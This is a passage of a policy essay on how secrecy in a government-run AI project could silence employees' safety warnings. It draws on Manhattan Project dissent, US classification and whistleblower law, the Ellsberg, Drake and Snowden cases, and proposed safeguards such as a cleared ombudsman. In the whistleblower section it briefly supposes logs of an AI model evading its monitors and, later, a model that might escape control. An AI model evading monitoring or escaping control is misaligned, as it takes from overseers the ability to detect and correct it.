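Secrecy has advanced further than state control. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the government's pre-release reviews or say which companies took part. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force, which includes the FBI, to protect America's lead in AI from "compromise" (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). After an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta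 and Croxton, 2026). Such controls make theft harder but leave fewer people able to notice a danger.

### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project began partly because of a 1939 letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might build one. Situational Awareness recounts that Roosevelt set up a committee, but Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and Szilard thought slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. When scientists later wanted to restrain the project, their warnings had to pass through the people running it.

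Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its effort, and he asked to leave. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, which he rebutted. They let him go that December on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. He told them he was leaving out of concern for his wife in Poland, and published a full account only in 1985. The sacrifice of resigning can make a warning more credible only if other people know the reason for the resignation.

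In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report on the bomb's political consequences. They predicted an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. Franck took the report to Washington for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, but had to leave it with an aide. Four days later a panel of senior project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration they could propose was likely to end the war.

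Szilard and 69 colleagues then signed a petition he had organised, asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard submitted it through official channels on 19 July. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August, a week after the order to use the bomb went out.

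| Warning | Who received it | Who did not | What followed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat's departure, December 1944 | The head of the British team and security officers | His colleagues | Nothing | 0 |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Stimson's aide | Probably Truman, and perhaps Stimson himself | Advisers rejected a demonstration | 1 |
| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | Groves, then Stimson's office | Truman | Nothing | 0 |

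Secrecy was not the only reason these warnings failed. Truman's advisers had considered a demonstration and rejected it, and he might well have agreed with them even if he had read the warnings in full. The scientists were also divided. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States first, and 15% would have left the choice to the military. But the scientists could not put their case to Congress, which had funded the project without most members knowing what it was.

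Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes that scientists have considerable influence. Those who worked on the Manhattan Project had most of their influence before it was fully under way and after the bombing of Hiroshima made it public. In 1945 and 1946, many of them lobbied publicly against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

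### What the law lets a cleared employee say

Under a 2009 executive order, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. A private company's model does not become classified just because it is dangerous. But the government could classify its own test results on that model, and a contract or takeover could bring much more of the work under the order. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who might be embarrassed usually make the first decision about what to classify.

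The Atomic Energy Act goes further by treating data on the design of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no government ties. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere. The rule does not cover AI models as such, so Congress would have to write an equivalent. Such a law might suit AI poorly, since millions of people use products built with the methods it would hide. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

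The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each offence, to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. The Act has no public-interest defence, so a defendant cannot ask a jury to acquit because the disclosure revealed a real danger. Judges have generally kept evidence of good motives out of these trials.

A lawful route does exist. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency who has an "urgent concern" can use the following procedure:

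1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within the government.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly, after telling the inspector general and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

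An "urgent concern" includes serious abuses and violations of law, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". Logs of a model evading its monitors might well qualify, but a researcher who thought the next model would be uncontrollable could be told that this was an opinion about policy.

The procedure also depends on the official who passes complaints to Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it back for weeks, after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. It reached Congress that September, after the inspector general told the committees it existed, and it helped start an impeachment inquiry. Clayton now holds the same post and also leads a force charged with keeping the United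 States ahead in AI. If an intelligence agency ran the project, complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general would go through him.

Retaliation against these employees and contractors is illegal, but they generally have to seek a remedy inside the executive branch rather than in court. Judges are also very reluctant to review the loss of a security clearance, which an employee would need to work on the project.

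### Ellsberg, Drake and Snowden

| | Daniel Ellsberg | Thomas Drake | Edward Snowden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he revealed | A secret history of the Vietnam War | Waste and surveillance at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Mass surveillance by the NSA |
| Channel | Senators, then newspapers in 1971 | Managers, investigators and congressional staff, then a reporter | Journalists, in 2013 |
| Personal cost | Charges carrying up to 115 years, which a judge threw out in 1973 | Loss of his career and charges carrying up to 35 years; pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour | Espionage Act charges and exile in Russia |
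| Government action | Statements and hearings; the effect on the war is unclear | A Pentagon audit | A law ending one surveillance programme |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the Pentagon Papers, first gave parts of the study to Senator William Fulbright, an opponent of the Vietnam War, who did not release them. Newspapers began publishing it in June 1971, and the Supreme Court refused to stop them 17 days later. At Ellsberg's trial, the judge did not let him tell the jury why he had copied the study. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary of Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office.

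Drake, a senior NSA official, came closest to following the rules. He complained to his superiors, helped congressional staff and gave information to a Pentagon audit, which in 2004 supported much of the criticism of an expensive NSA programme called Trailblazer. The audit was classified, so the public could not see that his complaints had merit. He later spoke to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter, but insisted that he gave her nothing classified. The government dropped the felony charges against him in 2011. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, but the programme was already over budget and struggling, so Drake's part in ending it is uncertain.

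Snowden, a contractor, had the clearest effect. In June 2015, two years after the first articles, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The intelligence committees already knew about the programme. Senator Ron Wyden, who had been informed through secret channels, objected to it for years but could not change the policy or lawfully tell the public what it was. Three months before Snowden's disclosures, he asked the Director of National Intelligence at an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said no.

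Snowden also took many files unrelated to Americans' phone records, and officials said their release damaged legitimate intelligence work. An AI leak could do more damage, because a government can change a surveillance method after a leak but cannot take back a model's design or weights once a rival has copied them.

### Could secrecy help a warning?

The best example in favour of a secret channel also comes from the Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research and could have recommended stopping it. Hans Bethe and others checked the calculation and found that the reaction could not sustain itself. Within weeks, scientists had taken a warning of global catastrophe to a senior official who understood it, without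 going to the press.

An AI employee today has no equivalent to Compton, but a state project might have one official with both the expertise to judge a warning and the authority to stop the work. The employee could show that official the full design without fear of a trade-secrets lawsuit. A single project might also remove the excuse that if one American company stopped, another would carry on. A secret project could therefore handle technical warnings better than the present arrangement does, provided the employee's superiors are willing to listen.

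But physicists could calculate the answer to Teller's question, and nobody wanted to proceed if the answer was bad. A warning that the next model might escape control would leave more room for argument, and the official who heard it would also have to answer for any delay. NASA's managers were in that position before the Challenger launch.

The Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict for decades, because until 1975 it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the commission funded, argued publicly that its radiation limits could allow thousands of extra cancer deaths a year if the whole population received the permitted dose. They could argue their case at scientific meetings because their findings were not classified. The laboratory cut most of Tamplin's staff, but in 1971 the commission proposed much stricter limits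 on reactor emissions. Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because of its conflicting roles.

The Super Intelligence Force already combines such roles. The FTC is investigating AI companies while its chairman helps lead the force, which is meant to keep them ahead. The Pentagon official who, according to Stan, will build the incident-reporting system belongs to a department that buys their models. The conflict of interest would be sharper if the government trained the models itself, because an incident report would then be evidence against the government.

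### Proposed safeguards

Aschenbrenner noted that Harry Truman, as vice-president, had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project. Senate confirmation would give some legislators a reason to ask questions early, but it would not protect an employee who answered them.

In 2014 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed a "public accountability" defence for people who break secrecy laws in the reasonable belief that they are exposing serious wrongdoing or systemic error, even if what they expose is legal. This would suit AI well because a dangerous training run may be legal. Critics fear such a defence would let any employee decide which secrets to keep, though a jury would still have to agree that the disclosure was justified.

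Other proposals would widen the lawful channels. Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna introduced a bill in 2020 that, among other changes, would have let whistleblowers give classified information about electronic surveillance to any member of Congress, not just the intelligence committees. It did not pass, and an AI project would need its own rule. In 2023 Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill to strengthen protection for contractors' employees, including when a federal official tells the contractor to retaliate. That protection would matter especially if the project took the form Aschenbrenner expected, with researchers still on company payrolls.

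An ombudsman with a security clearance could help with warnings that officials might dismiss as opinion. The office would be a cleared version of the independent body that the right-to-warn letter asked for. The State Department's Dissent Channel, set up in 1971, is a partial model. Diplomats can use it to object to a policy and are guaranteed a reply from senior staff, though not a change of policy.

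Congress could also appoint an inspector general solely for the AI project, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan in 2008. This official could hire engineers who can read test logs, and could report to Congress on a fixed schedule. But a president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one for Afghanistan.
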